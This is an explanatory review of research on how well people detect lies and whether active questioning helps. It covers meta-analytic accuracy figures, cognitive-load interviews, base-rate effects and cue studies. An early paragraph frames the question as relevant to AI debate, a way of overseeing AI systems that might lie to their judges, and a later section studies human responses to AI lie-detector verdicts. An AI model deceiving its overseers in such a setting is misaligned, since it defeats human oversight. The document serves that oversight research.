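# How well people detect lies, and whether questioning the speaker helps

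## How lie detection is studied, and what would count as questioning helping

Lie detection without instruments means trying to judge whether a statement is true from what the speaker says and how they say it. Police officers, customs officers, jurors and job interviewers all do this as part of their duties. Psychologists and communication researchers have run experiments on it since at least the 1940s. Their best-known result is that people who watch or listen to strangers are right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

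Most of the people in those experiments could only watch. In *Increasing Cognitive Load to Facilitate Lie Detection*, Vrij, Mann and colleagues (2007) blamed the poor results partly on this passive approach and proposed that questioners do something to make liars and truth tellers look more different. This is generally called active questioning, which means asking questions chosen to bring out a difference rather than watching or holding an ordinary conversation. Some researchers report large gains from it, while others find that the gain is small or depends on what the questioner already knows.

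The answer matters to people who work on AI oversight. One proposal for checking AI systems more capable than their overseers is to have competing systems argue in front of a judge who could not assess the question alone (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026, *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*). The proposal rests on the central claim of *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving, Christiano and Amodei added that whether the claim is true in any particular setting is an empirical matter.

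### The standard experiment

In a lie detection study, the sender lies or tells the truth, and the judge decides which. A judge who only watches, listens or reads is an observer, and one who asks the questions is an interviewer.

In the usual procedure, as Hartwig and Bond (2011) describe it in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, researchers film people, typically college students, making true or deliberately false statements about their attitudes or about events they saw or took part in. Other people, the judges, then watch the films and classify each statement by these "senders" as a truth or a lie. The studies are mostly small. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled results from 384 groups of judges and found that a typical study had 41 judges and 16 statements, each from a different sender, with a typical statement lasting 52 seconds. In 343 of the groups, exactly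 half of the statements were lies. The judge does not know the sender, has nothing to check the statement against and must decide on the spot.

In an experiment by Vrij and colleagues, forty students played Connect 4 with a stranger who was working for the researchers. Two people interrupted the game, one to wipe a blackboard and the other to look for a wallet, and the wallet's owner then announced that £10 was missing from it. Another forty students never played. They took the £10, read a description of the game and the interruptions, and had to claim that they had been there. A uniformed police officer, who did not know which students were lying, interviewed all eighty. The researchers promised £10 to anyone who convinced him and said that anyone who failed would have to write a statement about what had really happened.

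Half of the liars and half of the truth tellers described the game in as much detail as they could. The rest had to tell the story backwards, which the researchers expected to be especially hard for someone who was also lying. Trained raters counted details, pauses, movements and other features of each interview. In a second experiment, 55 other police officers watched some of the films and judged whether each speaker was lying. Using two experiments made it possible to measure the speakers' behavior separately from the officers' judgments.

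### Variants, and what the design leaves out

The most important difference between studies, for finding out whether questioning helps, is who asks the questions. The judge talked with the sender in only 33 of the 384 groups that Bond and DePaulo pooled. In 224 groups the sender talked with somebody else while the judge watched, and in the remaining 127 the sender spoke alone or to a passive listener. Most of what researchers know about accuracy therefore comes from judges who had no say in what the sender was asked.

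Wright, Berry and Bird (2013), in *Deceptively simple*, consider this lack of interaction more worrying than other common criticisms of laboratory lies. They seated 51 adults in small circles and had them take turns giving a true or false opinion for about 20 seconds, on topics such as a ban on smoking in public places, while the others marked each speech as truth or lie. The most believable speaker and the most accurate judge each won £50. Speakers therefore sat face to face with listeners who had a financial reason to judge them correctly, but the listeners couldn't question them before deciding.

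Stakes vary as well. In a little over half of the pooled groups, the senders had no particular reason to want to succeed. Critics object that a lie told with the experimenter's permission and with nothing at stake will show few of the signs of a serious one. Wright and colleagues reply that most everyday lies are trivial too. They also cite an experiment that found judges no more accurate on lies told without permission, and a pooled analysis of 11 studies in which permission affected only one behaviour, smiling. This is a fair defence of using the laboratory to study everyday lies, but a weaker one for police interviews, where a suspect may face prison rather than the £10 at stake in the laboratory.

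Researchers usually decide who lies. Some have let senders choose, which is more realistic, but Wright and colleagues point out that fewer people then lie, and those who do may pick subjects on which they already have a confident story. Assigning people to lie avoids that problem but makes them tell lies they would never have told otherwise.

Bond and DePaulo had a different reservation, that the design excludes most of the information people use elsewhere. When people recall how they discovered a lie, they seldom mention the liar's behaviour at the time and more often describe learning of it from physical evidence or a third party, often days or months later. The communication researcher Timothy Levine, in *Deception and Deception Detection*, a summary of his own work, likewise holds that most lies outside the laboratory come to light through confessions or evidence. An interviewer with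 such evidence has information that the observer in the standard experiment lacks, so a result about one may not apply to the other.

### The measures

Accuracy is the percentage of lie-or-truth judgments that are correct. Truth bias is the tendency to judge statements true more often than not, whether or not they are, and researchers usually measure it as the percentage of statements a judge calls true. The base rate is the share of statements in a setting that are lies. Levine gives the formula that connects them, which he developed with Hee Sun Park:

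accuracy = (accuracy on truths × share of truths) + (accuracy on lies × share of lies)

An invented example shows why all the parts matter. Four judges each hear 50 true statements and 50 lies. The last column applies the same two accuracy rates to a setting where only 10 statements in 100 are lies.

| Judge | Truths called true (of 50) | Lies called lies (of 50) | Accuracy | Accuracy with 10 lies in 100 |
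|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes everyone | 50 | 0 | 50% | 90% |
| Trusting | 35 | 20 | 55% | 67% |
| Suspicious | 25 | 30 | 55% | 51% |
| Discerning | 35 | 30 | 65% | 69% |

The judge who believes everyone scores 50% without any ability to detect lies. The suspicious judge catches 30 lies to the trusting judge's 20, but is no more accurate, because he also wrongly disbelieves ten more truth tellers. An interview method that only made people warier would produce the same pattern, and would look like a success in a study that reported accuracy on lies alone. The discerning judge also catches 30 lies, but believes as many truth tellers as the trusting judge does, which is the pattern needed to support a claim of better lie detection.

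The last column shows why laboratory figures may not hold elsewhere. Where lies are rare, believing everyone is more accurate than any of the alternatives. Even the discerning judge would call 33 statements lies, and 27 of them would be true. *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, by Levine, Clare and colleagues, reports the same effect in three experiments with 568 participants in all. Accuracy rose in a straight line as the share of honest statements increased, both for judges who took part in the conversation and for those who watched.

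When half the statements are lies and half are truths, the percentage judged correctly is a reasonable measure of accuracy. Statisticians often prefer d-prime, which measures how well judges distinguish lies from truths, separately from how readily they believe people in general. Bond and DePaulo calculated both measures for 207 groups of judges and found them almost interchangeable, with a correlation of .988.

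A cue is anything in a sender's behaviour or words that differs between lies and truths, such as the number of details in a story. To compare cues measured on different scales, researchers use the effect size d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. If true stories average 20 details and false ones 16, and the standard deviation is 8, then d is 0.5. A judge might rely on the detail count alone, calling a story true when its count is above the midpoint between the two averages. If the counts for truths and for lies each follow a bell curve with the same spread, this judge would be right about 54% of the time when d is 0.2, 60% when d is 0.5, and only 69% even when d is 1.0.

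Researchers also use d for verdicts, where it can mislead. From the same studies that gave the 54% figure, Bond and DePaulo put people's ability to tell lies from truths at a d of about 0.40, a middling effect by the standards of social psychology. The two figures are compatible because this d measures the judges' success relative to how much judges differ from one another, which is only a little, and not the number of lies they caught.

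The number of senders also matters in any study. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* explains how the same verdicts can be used to score each sender, by the share of judges who classified that person correctly and the share who believed that person. Senders differ from one another more than judges do, according to Levine et al. (2021), whose simulations suggest that experiments with few senders risk results peculiar to those individuals. Having a hundred judges watch the same eight people does not remove that risk.

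### Four claims about questioning

The case for active questioning usually runs as a single argument, but it contains four claims:

1. Lying takes more effort than telling the truth.
2. The right questions widen the difference between liars and truth tellers.
3. A judge can see the difference.
4. The judge's verdict therefore improves.

Each needs its own evidence, and the sections that follow test them in turn. Any of them can hold while the next one fails.

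Vrij and colleagues list several reasons why lying should take more mental effort than telling the truth: a liar has to invent a story, suppress the truth, control his or her own manner and watch whether the listener believes it. They add that lying is harder only when the liar cares about being believed and the truth comes easily to mind for both the liar and the truth-teller. Someone honestly trying to remember an ordinary afternoon from months ago may work harder than someone reciting an invented story. A liar who is thinking hard may also show very little sign of it.

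A demanding question burdens honest people too, so it widens the difference between liars and truth tellers only if it burdens liars more. Testing this requires comparing interviews with and without the added demand. In the Connect 4 study, telling the story backwards burdened liars more on some measures. Among students who told the story backwards, truth tellers mentioned an average of 9.0 things they had heard and liars 5.4. Among those who told it in the normal order, liars mentioned more, 8.9 against 6.3, though that gap could be due to chance. Of the 14 signs of mental effort that the researchers had predicted, six separated liars from truth tellers in the backwards interviews and one did in the ordinary interviews.

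That one sign shows that a real difference can fail to help a judge, or even mislead one. In the ordinary interviews, liars moved their hands and fingers less than truth tellers did. Most people believe that liars fidget more, so an observer who noticed the difference would probably have drawn the wrong conclusion. In the backwards interviews, liars spoke more slowly, hesitated more and gave less detail, which people already find suspicious. The watching officers rated those liars as thinking harder than the truth tellers, at 4.9 against 3.8 on a seven-point scale, whereas their ratings of the two groups barely differed in the ordinary interviews. Hartwig and Bond similarly conclude from their pooled data that judges go wrong mainly because the cues are weak, and that increasing the differences between liars and truth tellers is more promising than teaching people which cues to look for.

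A judge can notice that a sender is struggling and still believe the sender, or can disbelieve everyone who struggles, including honest people. Researchers therefore have to count the verdicts separately and compare them with those of judges who saw the same kind of senders answer ordinary questions. The comparison matters because questioning can also increase belief. Levine describes a "probing effect", in which merely hearing a sender questioned makes judges more likely to believe the answer but no more accurate, although he also finds that strategic questions can raise accuracy.

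The officers who watched the backwards interviews were right 58% of the time, and those who watched the ordinary ones 46%. Accuracy was 60% against 42% on lies and 56% against 50% on truths, so the improvement did not come only from judging more people to be lying. The 12-point gap still somewhat overstates the benefit, because the comparison group did worse than guessing. Against the usual 54%, the gain would be four points. Each group of officers also saw only twelve speakers, six of them lying. Vrij and colleagues answer that the difference between conditions matters more than the level of accuracy, and that they had made lying easier by telling the liars what the truth tellers had experienced. Both points are reasonable, but neither changes the fact that the officers only watched films of a colleague reading out a fixed instruction, whereas an interviewer has to think up the next question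 while listening to the last answer.

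## Studies of people who watch or listen without asking questions

The 54% figure, the usual benchmark for interview methods, comes from Bond and DePaulo, who gathered all the English-language research they could find up to 2005. They included 206 documents, which covered 24,483 judges and 4,435 senders. The oldest dated from 1941, and about a third were unpublished. They left out studies that trained the judges, told them what to pay attention to or gave them an aid such as a polygraph, and studies in which judge and sender already knew each other. Their result therefore describes people judging strangers on the spot, with no help.

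### An average with little spread

Judges in 292 groups sorted statements into truths and lies and were right 53.98% of the time on average. The best group reached 73% and the worst 31%, but half the groups fell between 50% and 58%, and fewer than one in seven scored above 60%.

The extreme results came from small studies. When Bond and DePaulo plotted each group's accuracy against the number of judgments behind it, the results of small studies varied widely, while those of large studies were close to the average. The largest study, with 10,304 judgments, found an accuracy of 54.3%. Chance produces this pattern when most studies are measuring roughly the same thing, and Bond and DePaulo concluded that chance was the most likely explanation for the occasional accuracy rate of 70%.

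Chance accounts for an estimated 45% of the variance in accuracy between studies. The remaining variation has a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points. If the underlying accuracy rates follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie between 45% and 63%. Conditions therefore make some difference, but a method that reliably reached 70% would be well outside that range.

Judges correctly judged 61% of the truths and 47.5% of the lies. Groups that caught more lies also tended to disbelieve more truths (the correlation between the two accuracy rates was -.53), so the experiments differed much more in how suspicious their judges were than in how well those judges told lies from truths.

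The d of about 0.40 from the same data is larger than the average effect in 60% of the 474 lines of social psychology research that Bond and DePaulo used for comparison. Judges called 61% of truths true and 52% of lies true, a gap of nine points. Since d is this gap divided by the standard deviation among judges, the standard deviation must have been roughly 21 points. Much of that spread comes from short tests, because a judge who hears only eight truths can easily call four or six of them true by luck. Longer tests would reduce the spread and raise d even if the judges were no better at detecting lies.

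### What raises accuracy and what does not

Bond and DePaulo examined the influence of six factors in two ways. They pooled experiments that had varied one factor, and compared all studies that had a given feature with all those that lacked it. The experiments are better evidence, because studies that differ in one respect usually differ in others too.

| Comparison | Experiments that varied it | Accuracy across all studies |
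|---|---|---|
| Picture only, against picture with sound | lower, d = 0.44 | 50.5% against 54.0% |
| Motivated senders, against unmotivated | higher, d = 0.17 | 53.9% against 53.4% |
| Prepared senders, against unprepared | lower, d = 0.14 | 53.7% against 53.2% |
| Judge has seen the sender before, against not | higher, 55.9% against 52.3% | 54.2% against 53.4% |
| Expert judges, against others | no clear difference, d = -0.03 | 54.5% against 53.3% |
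| Judge talks with the sender, against looking on | no clear difference, d = 0.08 | 52.3% against 54.1% |

Sound matters most to how well people detect lies. Judges who watched silent film were practically guessing, and even those who read a transcript did better. Sound alone worked about as well as sound and picture together. Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection*, tested 246 people and likewise found no significant difference in telling truths from lies among those who heard a statement, read it or watched it with sound. Bond and DePaulo suspect that judges watching silent film have little to go on but their stereotype of a liar as a tormented person who fidgets and looks away. These results are mildly encouraging for active questioning, which works mainly through what the speaker says.

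Speakers' motivation had a clearer effect on whether judges believed them than on how accurately judges told lies from truths. Speakers with a reason to want to be believed looked less honest, whether or not they were lying. Judges watching silent film called 47% of these speakers' statements true, compared with 54% for other speakers. Motivation made no difference when judges listened to sound recordings. An honest suspect with a lot to lose may therefore look like a liar.

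Unplanned lies were slightly easier to catch than prepared ones, which supports the idea behind asking unanticipated questions. Seeing the sender beforehand helped more. It raised judges' accuracy by nearly four percentage points, perhaps because they learned how that person normally talks.

Professional experience made no measurable difference to accuracy. The pooled studies included 2,842 people whose work exposes them to lies, among them police officers, judges, psychiatrists, job interviewers and auditors. In 19 studies they judged the same statements as people without such experience, and the difference in accuracy (d = -0.025, 95% confidence interval -0.105 to 0.055) was too small to allow more than a trivial advantage. Across the whole literature the experts were about one percentage point more accurate, but this difference disappeared when Bond and DePaulo adjusted for other differences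 between the studies. The experts were somewhat more suspicious, calling 52% of statements true, compared with 56% for others. Most of them, however, were watching recordings of someone else's conversation. A few trials report near-perfect scores for expert interviewers, who asked their own questions.

### Talking with the sender

Eleven experiments compared judges who talked with the speaker to judges who only observed. Those who talked with the speaker distinguished lies from truths with a d of 0.286, compared with 0.209 for the observers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The confidence interval extends to an advantage of about 0.18 for the judges in the conversation, which is consistent with a small benefit but not a large one.

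Being in the conversation made people more trusting. In five studies that measured belief, judges rated the person they were talking to as more truthful than onlookers did (d = 0.26). Across the whole literature, judges who took part in the conversation called 65% of statements true, compared with 56% for onlookers, and were slightly less accurate. The literature-wide comparison includes only 18 groups of judges who took part, so the five studies deserve more weight. Bond and DePaulo's explanation is that calling a statement a lie implies that the speaker is a liar, which people are reluctant to think of someone they are dealing with.

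The eleven experiments show that taking part in a conversation gives a judge little or no advantage over listening to it. They don't test whether questioning works, because the onlooker hears the same questions and answers as the person asking. If a well-chosen question makes a liar easier to detect, both judges become more accurate and the difference between them stays at zero. To find out whether better questions help, researchers have to vary the questions.

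Bond and DePaulo recorded whether the sender was talking to someone, and to whom, but not what that person asked, and they excluded studies that instructed judges in how to detect lies. Their data therefore give only a rough hint about whether questioning helps. Judges were right 54.1% of the time when they watched a sender talk with somebody else, and 52.6% of the time when the sender spoke alone or to a silent listener. Ordinary conversation may add one or two percentage points, though other differences between the studies could also explain the gap.

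### Whether the laboratory makes people look worse than they are

Critics object that laboratory lies are trivial and that speakers do not converse freely, and legal scholars complain that the laboratory leaves out features of a real investigation or trial. Bond and DePaulo answered that researchers had already tried to meet these complaints by studying murderers' lies, lies to lovers, lies in criminal interrogations and lies that nobody had authorised. Accuracy in those studies stayed within a few percentage points of 50%. They described a recurring pattern in which a scholar blames low accuracy on some flaw in earlier methods, corrects it, runs a new study and declares the new result uniquely valid. Accuracy sometimes rose, but never enough to be of much practical use.

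The reply works well against the complaint about stakes, since even experiments that deliberately varied motivation found only a small effect. It is weaker against a complaint about missing information. Bond and DePaulo themselves pointed out that judges in these studies know nothing of a sender's motives, although people outside the laboratory use motives all the time, as jurors do when they discount an expert witness who took a fee. Experimenters also make everyone lie, including people who hardly ever would, which removes anything a judge might have learned from a person's character.

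Another gap was that only about 12% of the groups of judges had any special incentive to be right. In an experiment described in *Why Don't People Lie More*, students at the University of California, San Diego, each recorded two videos about a news event, one true and one false, for a total of 200. The students earned money for being convincing, and online judges earned money for being right. According to the paper, the judges were still not much better than chance. The students had expected to be believed 67% of the time when telling the truth and 51% when lying, so they overestimated how much their honesty would show.

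One later study suggests that the restriction to English-language reports matters less than it might seem. In *Arabic within culture forensic interviews*, 217 Arabic-speaking observers each judged one interviewee. Of those who saw a truth teller, 79% were right, compared with 47% of those who saw a liar. Overall, 63% were right, which is well above the usual figure, but the researchers had told some observers which cues to pay attention to, and a single judgment per person gives an imprecise estimate.

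Another defence of people's ability to detect lies is that they do it unconsciously, and that asking them for a verdict hides the ability. On this view, unconscious detection lets people avoid the social consequences of confronting a liar. *Can ordinary people detect deception after all*, a reply to this theory, objects that the data do not support all of the theory's claims. Even if the ability exists, it would be of little use to an investigator who has to reach a conscious decision.

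### Presuming honesty, and the arithmetic of base rates

People believe more than half of what they hear, even in experiments about lying. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, a summary of his own theory, Levine argues that people presume honesty and don't consider that a statement might be false unless something triggers suspicion. He regards this presumption as useful because communication would break down without it and most people are honest most of the time, though it leaves people open to the occasional lie. The idea goes back to his first experiment on deception, published in 1990, in which he and a colleague made some judges highly suspicious and found that even these judges believed what they heard more often than not.

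Laboratory judges cannot be this unquestioning, because the experimenter has just asked them to look for lies. Bond and DePaulo therefore suspected that people are more trusting in daily life than in their data, where judges rated about 56% of statements true. Their data also contain exceptions to this bias towards belief. For example, judges disbelieved the motivated senders on silent film more often than not. Levine reports that he has never found a bias towards disbelief in his own experiments.

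Levine also uses the theory to explain why accuracy is just above 50%. He argues that most people lie well, that how honest someone seems has little to do with how honest they are, and that a few transparent liars account for nearly all of the success. In Bond and DePaulo's data, judges wrongly disbelieved 39% of truths and correctly disbelieved 47.5% of lies. If they disbelieved competent liars at the same 39% rate and caught every transparent one, about one liar in seven would have to be transparent to produce the 47.5%. If Levine is right, questions that expose only people who were already lying badly will add little, and a questioning method should be judged by how well it exposes the other six in seven liars.

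The table shows the results of the previous section's formula at different base rates, using Bond and DePaulo's accuracy rates of 61.3% for truths and 47.5% for lies. It also shows the share of "lie" verdicts that would be correct and the accuracy of someone who believed everything.

| Lies per 100 statements | Accuracy | "Lie" verdicts that are correct | Accuracy from believing everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
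| 10 | 60% | 12% | 90% |
| 25 | 58% | 29% | 75% |
| 50 | 54% | 55% | 50% |
| 75 | 51% | 79% | 25% |
| 90 | 49% | 92% | 10% |

Where one statement in ten is a lie, seven out of eight accusations of lying would be false. The same rates also imply that believing everyone is more accurate than judging case by case when fewer than 45 statements in 100 are lies, and that disbelieving everyone is more accurate when more than 54 are. Judging case by case is the most accurate approach only between those two figures, a narrow range that includes the even split used in the standard experiment. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines Bond and DePaulo's data using truth-default theory, and one of its main subjects is how the 50–50 split used in nearly all studies affects their results.

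These calculations assume that judges are equally suspicious everywhere and that both kinds of error are equally bad. Bond and DePaulo doubted the first assumption, because people have some idea of where lies are common, and liars who can choose will go where others are trusting. The second assumption can also fail, since a customs officer, for example, may accept many needless searches to find one smuggler. Still, Levine and colleagues found that the linear effect of base rates held both for strangers and for people who already knew each other.

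A hypothetical interview method might raise accuracy on lies from 47.5% to 60% but lower accuracy on truths from 61% to 55%. In a laboratory study where half the statements are lies, overall accuracy would rise by three points, from 54.4% to 57.5%. In a setting where one statement in ten is a lie, it would fall by more than four points.

### Good judges, and people who think they are good judges

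In a second pooled analysis in 2008, Bond and DePaulo examined whether averages could hide a minority of gifted judges. Levine et al. report that Bond and DePaulo estimated the standard deviation among senders to be about seven times that among judges. Judges' age, education, cognitive ability and personality traits such as extroversion have shown no correlation with accuracy.

Levine et al. reanalysed an unusually large experiment in which 50 people each answered eight short questions, on matters such as their favourite holiday destination, and judged one another's answers. Of the 19,348 usable judgments, 55% were correct. Accuracy varied among speakers with a standard deviation of eight percentage points, and among judges with one of three. The spread among judges is hardly more than chance would produce, since 50 equally able judges making nearly 400 judgments each would show a standard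 deviation of about 2.5 points. Judges varied more in how often they believed people, with a standard deviation of nine points. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments* reaches a similar conclusion, citing a large replication effort in which generally trusting people believed more statements but were no better or worse at telling lies from truths.

A few people score very high, some of them by luck. On a typical 16-statement test, about one guesser in a hundred would get 13 or more right, so anyone looking for real talent has to test the high scorers again. Gary Bond (not the Charles Bond of the pooled studies) set out to do this in *Deception Detection Expertise* (2008), showing films of paroled felons to students and law enforcement personnel. He identified two experts, both correctional officers, who were more than 80% accurate in the first assessment. Such people may well exist, but they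 are too rare to affect the average or for an organisation to plan on having one.

Most people nevertheless believe they can spot a liar. *High confidence, low accuracy* (2026) compared 221 adults aged 18 to 36 with 109 aged 55 to 91, using videos of a person describing a picture truthfully or falsely. Both groups performed at about chance level and overestimated how well they had done. The older adults were more confident but no more accurate. Both groups relied more on how the speaker behaved than on what the speaker said, although behavior is the less useful evidence, judging by how little silent film reveals.

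Knowing better cues may not be enough to help people recognise lies. In the 2026 experiment by Bogaard and colleagues, people with more accurate beliefs about verbal cues rated true statements as slightly more credible, but they were no better at recognising lies.

### When a machine makes the accusation

Overconfidence does more harm when a judge has better evidence than his or her own impression. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, gave people verdicts from an invented AI lie detector. The 373 participants included in the analysis each read ten written accounts of events such as surgery, a car accident or a missed deadline, half of which contained lies. A slider next to each account showed the AI's verdict and its confidence, and participants answered on an identical slider. The detector was right 89% of the time for some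 participants and 54% of the time for others.

People resisted the AI's "lie" verdicts more than its "truth" verdicts. On a 100-point scale, they moved "lie" verdicts an average of 19 points towards "truth", and "truth" verdicts only five points towards "lie". They trusted the accurate detector more than the poor one, but still moved its "lie" verdicts by 17 points.

The researchers measured the loss of accuracy with a statistic called the area under the curve, the probability that a randomly chosen truth gets a higher truthfulness score than a randomly chosen lie. Guessing gives 0.50. The accurate detector scored 0.90 alone, and people using it scored 0.76. The poor detector scored 0.54 alone, and people using it scored 0.57, a difference that could be due to chance. Loconte and colleagues cite a similar result from an earlier experiment, in which an algorithm was 69% accurate by itself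 but accuracy fell to chance level once people could adjust or overrule it.

People departed further from the AI's verdict the more confident it was, but the scale itself produces some of this difference, so the title's claim about confident accusations needs some care. A participant who left every slider in the middle would be about five points away from an indecisive verdict and 45 away from a very confident one. The scale less easily explains why people treated accusations and "truth" verdicts differently, or the drop from 0.90 to 0.76.

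Loconte and colleagues offer two explanations. People who thought they could outperform the AI departed further from its verdicts, although the correlation was modest at 0.34. The detector also gave no reasons for its verdicts, and people may have been reluctant to accuse anyone without one, as truth-default theory would predict. Nobody in the experiment had anything to gain or lose from the verdict, so the results don't show what a police officer or an insurer would do. Whether people ask for the advice may also matter. In another experiment that Loconte and colleagues describe, people who had chosen to consult an algorithm were more willing to follow its accusations than people who received them without asking.

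Whether rejecting an accusation of lying is a mistake depends on how often the accuser is right. MSUToday (2025), Michigan State University's news service, described experiments in which AI systems judged whether people were lying. In one experiment, the AI was right about 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths. If half of all speakers were lying, a judge with those rates would accuse 83% of speakers, and 52% of its accusations would be correct. If one speaker in ten were lying, only 11% of its accusations would be correct, so a person who ignored them would usually be right.

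## Measurements of how liars and truth tellers differ

Judges who are right about 54% of the time may be relying on the wrong cues, or liars and truth tellers may differ very little in ways that judges can observe. Teaching judges better cues might help with the first problem, and finding questions that widen the difference might help with the second.

People's accounts of how they spot lies support the first explanation. Hartwig and Bond cite a survey of 58 countries. In 51 of them, the sign of lying that people mentioned most often was the liar's gaze. People also say that liars fidget, shift about and stumble over their words. But people often don't know what drives their own judgments, so settling the question requires measuring both how liars behave and which speakers judges disbelieve.

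### How liars behave

DePaulo and colleagues (2003), in *Cues to deception*, pooled 1,338 estimates of 158 cues. Liars talked for less time and gave fewer details than truth tellers. Their stories were somewhat less plausible and had fewer of the small imperfections and unusual details found in true ones. Liars also made a worse impression and were tenser, with wider pupils and higher-pitched voices. Looking away, fidgeting and blushing were not reliably linked to lying.

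Most of the differences between liars and truth tellers were tiny. Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, cite a median d of 0.10 across 88 behavioural cues, which means the two groups' scores on a typical cue overlap by 96%. A judge relying on one such cue would be right about 52% of the time.

### Comparing what liars do with what judges notice

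Hartwig and Bond tested the two explanations with the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik devised in the 1950s to study how people judge something they can't observe directly, as when a doctor infers cancer from symptoms or a judge infers lying from behaviour. The model gives each cue two correlations, numbers between −1 and 1 in which 0 means no relationship. One measures how closely the cue follows actual lying, and the other how closely it follows judges' suspicion. For the number of details in a story, the first is −.20, because liars give fewer details, and the second is −.37, because judges tend to disbelieve people who give few. Judges are therefore right to treat a lack of detail as some evidence of lying.

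To find out what makes judges suspicious, Hartwig and Bond pooled results for 4,638 senders and 66 cues. The table shows how some of these cues correlate with suspicion and with actual lying. Hartwig and Bond calculated the correlations with lying from DePaulo and colleagues' data. A positive number means that more of the cue goes with more suspicion or more lying.

| Cue | Correlation with lying | Correlation with judges' suspicion |
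|---|---|---|
| Number of details | −.20 | −.37 |
| Plausibility | −.11 | −.47 |
| Seeming ambivalent or inconsistent | .19 | .49 |
| Sounding uncertain | .14 | .43 |
| Seeming nervous | .12 | .30 |
| High voice | .14 | .07 |
| Eye contact | .00 | −.15 |
| Looking away | .05 | .28 |

Eye contact matters less to judges than the surveys imply. Thirty of the 66 cues were more strongly related to suspicion than looking away was. The strongest was seeming incompetent. Apparent competence had a correlation of −.59 with suspicion but, in three small studies, almost none with lying (−.02). Judges also tended to believe people with baby faces.

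Across the 57 cues with enough data on both lying and suspicion, the two sets of correlations were themselves correlated at .59, so the cues that accompany lying are broadly the ones that arouse suspicion. The sets differed mainly in strength and seldom in direction. Ignoring direction, the average cue had a correlation of .25 with suspicion and only .09 with lying. When Hartwig and Bond scaled down the correlations with suspicion to allow for this, only arm movements still differed by more than chance would explain.

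Because these two sets of figures came from different studies, Hartwig and Bond repeated the comparison in 25 groups of senders for whom researchers had measured both. The correlation was higher, at .72, though in individual groups it ranged from −.68 to .97. Judges were more accurate in the studies where the two sets matched more closely.

A judge can use several cues at once, so the full lens model combines them. The researcher first fits a formula that predicts from the cues who lied, then a second formula that predicts from the same cues whom the judges will suspect. The match is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. If the errors of the two formulas are unrelated, then

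accuracy = predictability of lying × predictability of suspicion × match

where accuracy is the correlation between lying and suspicion, rather than a percentage. Hartwig and Bond found an average of .36 for the predictability of lying, from 59 groups of senders, and .63 for the predictability of suspicion, from 30. They took the accuracy correlation, .21, from the earlier pooled studies of observers. Single studies did not report enough to calculate the match, so they obtained it by division:

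.21 = .36 × .63 × .93

According to the equation, giving judges a perfect match would raise accuracy only from .21 to .23, while making them perfectly consistent in how they use the cues would raise it to .33. For other things that people judge, cues predict the truth with an average correlation of .80. If lies were that predictable, judges would reach .47 without any improvement in match or consistency.

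The figure of .93 is less certain than the other numbers because any error in the three numbers used to calculate it also affects it, and those three come from different sets of studies. Hartwig and Bond also calculated that the match would fall to between .73 and .86 if the two formulas' errors were related as strongly as in research on other judgments. The correlations also describe the combined verdicts of groups of judges, which can be sensible even when the individual members' verdicts are erratic.

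Some direct evidence also counts against a close match. In 2018 the University of Edinburgh described a game in which players could lie whenever they liked. Researchers checked more than 1,100 utterances for 19 possible cues, such as pauses and shifts of gaze. Listeners reacted to the common cues within a few hundred milliseconds, but speakers were more likely to produce those cues when telling the truth. The result of one game can't outweigh a pooled analysis, but it is consistent with the wide range among the 25 groups.

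### How much a formula can detect

Hartwig and Bond (2014), in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, examined how well lies could be detected from the best use of all the measured cues. They pooled results from 144 groups of senders for whom researchers had predicted lying statistically from two or more cues. The predictions had a correlation of .52 with actual lying. Because a formula predicts more accurately on the statements used to create it than on new ones, they also estimated how well such formulas would work on new statements. The estimated correlation was .42, equivalent to classifying about 68% of statements correctly.

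That figure is well above 54%, but a human judge has a harder task. The researcher who builds the formula has many statements made in similar circumstances, knows which ones are lies, and works out the weights after coders have scored every cue. The judge hears one story and has to decide whether, say, 20 details is a lot for this person and this event. The 68% is best understood as an estimate of how much information trained coders can extract from behaviour, and so a rough limit for anyone using the same cues.

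Even that limit may be too high, because Hartwig and Bond calculated it from average figures instead of testing the formulas on new people. According to UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think* (2025), earlier research by the psychologist Leanne ten Brinke combined raised eyebrows, smiles, fewer words and tentative language such as "maybe" to identify deceptive appeals, some by murderers, with 90% accuracy. These findings did not hold up when she tested them on new cases.

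Replacing .36 with the 2014 correlation of .42 in the lens equation lowers the match to .79. A perfect match would then raise judges' accuracy from .21 to .26, while accuracy would rise to .40 if lies were as predictable as other things people judge. Weak cues are still the larger problem, but judges could improve their use of them more than the original calculation suggested.

In most of the 144 groups, the strongest single cue provided much of the information about who was lying. Its correlation with lying averaged .43, compared with .52 for all the cues together. Formulas with many cues were no better at distinguishing liars from truth tellers than formulas with few.

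Hartwig and Bond also tested the common objection that serious lies are easier to detect because liars can't fully hide strong emotion. They found correlations of .55 for highly motivated senders, most of whom were covering up a crime, and .54 for senders with no special motivation. They explain the similarity by arguing that an honest suspect in a police interview has as much reason to be tense as a guilty one. But only 16 of their 144 groups were highly motivated, so their result doesn't exclude a modest effect. DePaulo and colleagues had earlier found that individual cues were more pronounced when senders wanted to succeed, especially when the motive was tied to their identity rather than to money.

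The formulas also did no better when senders were interviewed than when they delivered a monologue, with a correlation of .52 in both cases. Hartwig and Bond had too few studies to separate ordinary interviews from those designed to strengthen cues, so this result is evidence only against the idea that questioning helps regardless of how it is done.

### Whether the measured differences are real

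Luke (2019), in *Lessons From Pinocchio*, used simulations to argue that many of the published effect sizes behind these figures may be greatly inflated. He blamed publication bias, the small number of estimates for each cue, and samples too small to detect weak effects reliably.

Suppose, for example, that a cue has a true d of 0.10 and researchers compare 20 liars with 20 truth tellers. The difference will be statistically significant only if the measured d is at least about 0.64, so most such studies will find no significant difference. The occasional study that finds one in the right direction will overstate it at least sixfold. If journals prefer to publish positive findings, the average published result will be far too large, and a later analyst who pools those results will also overestimate the difference.

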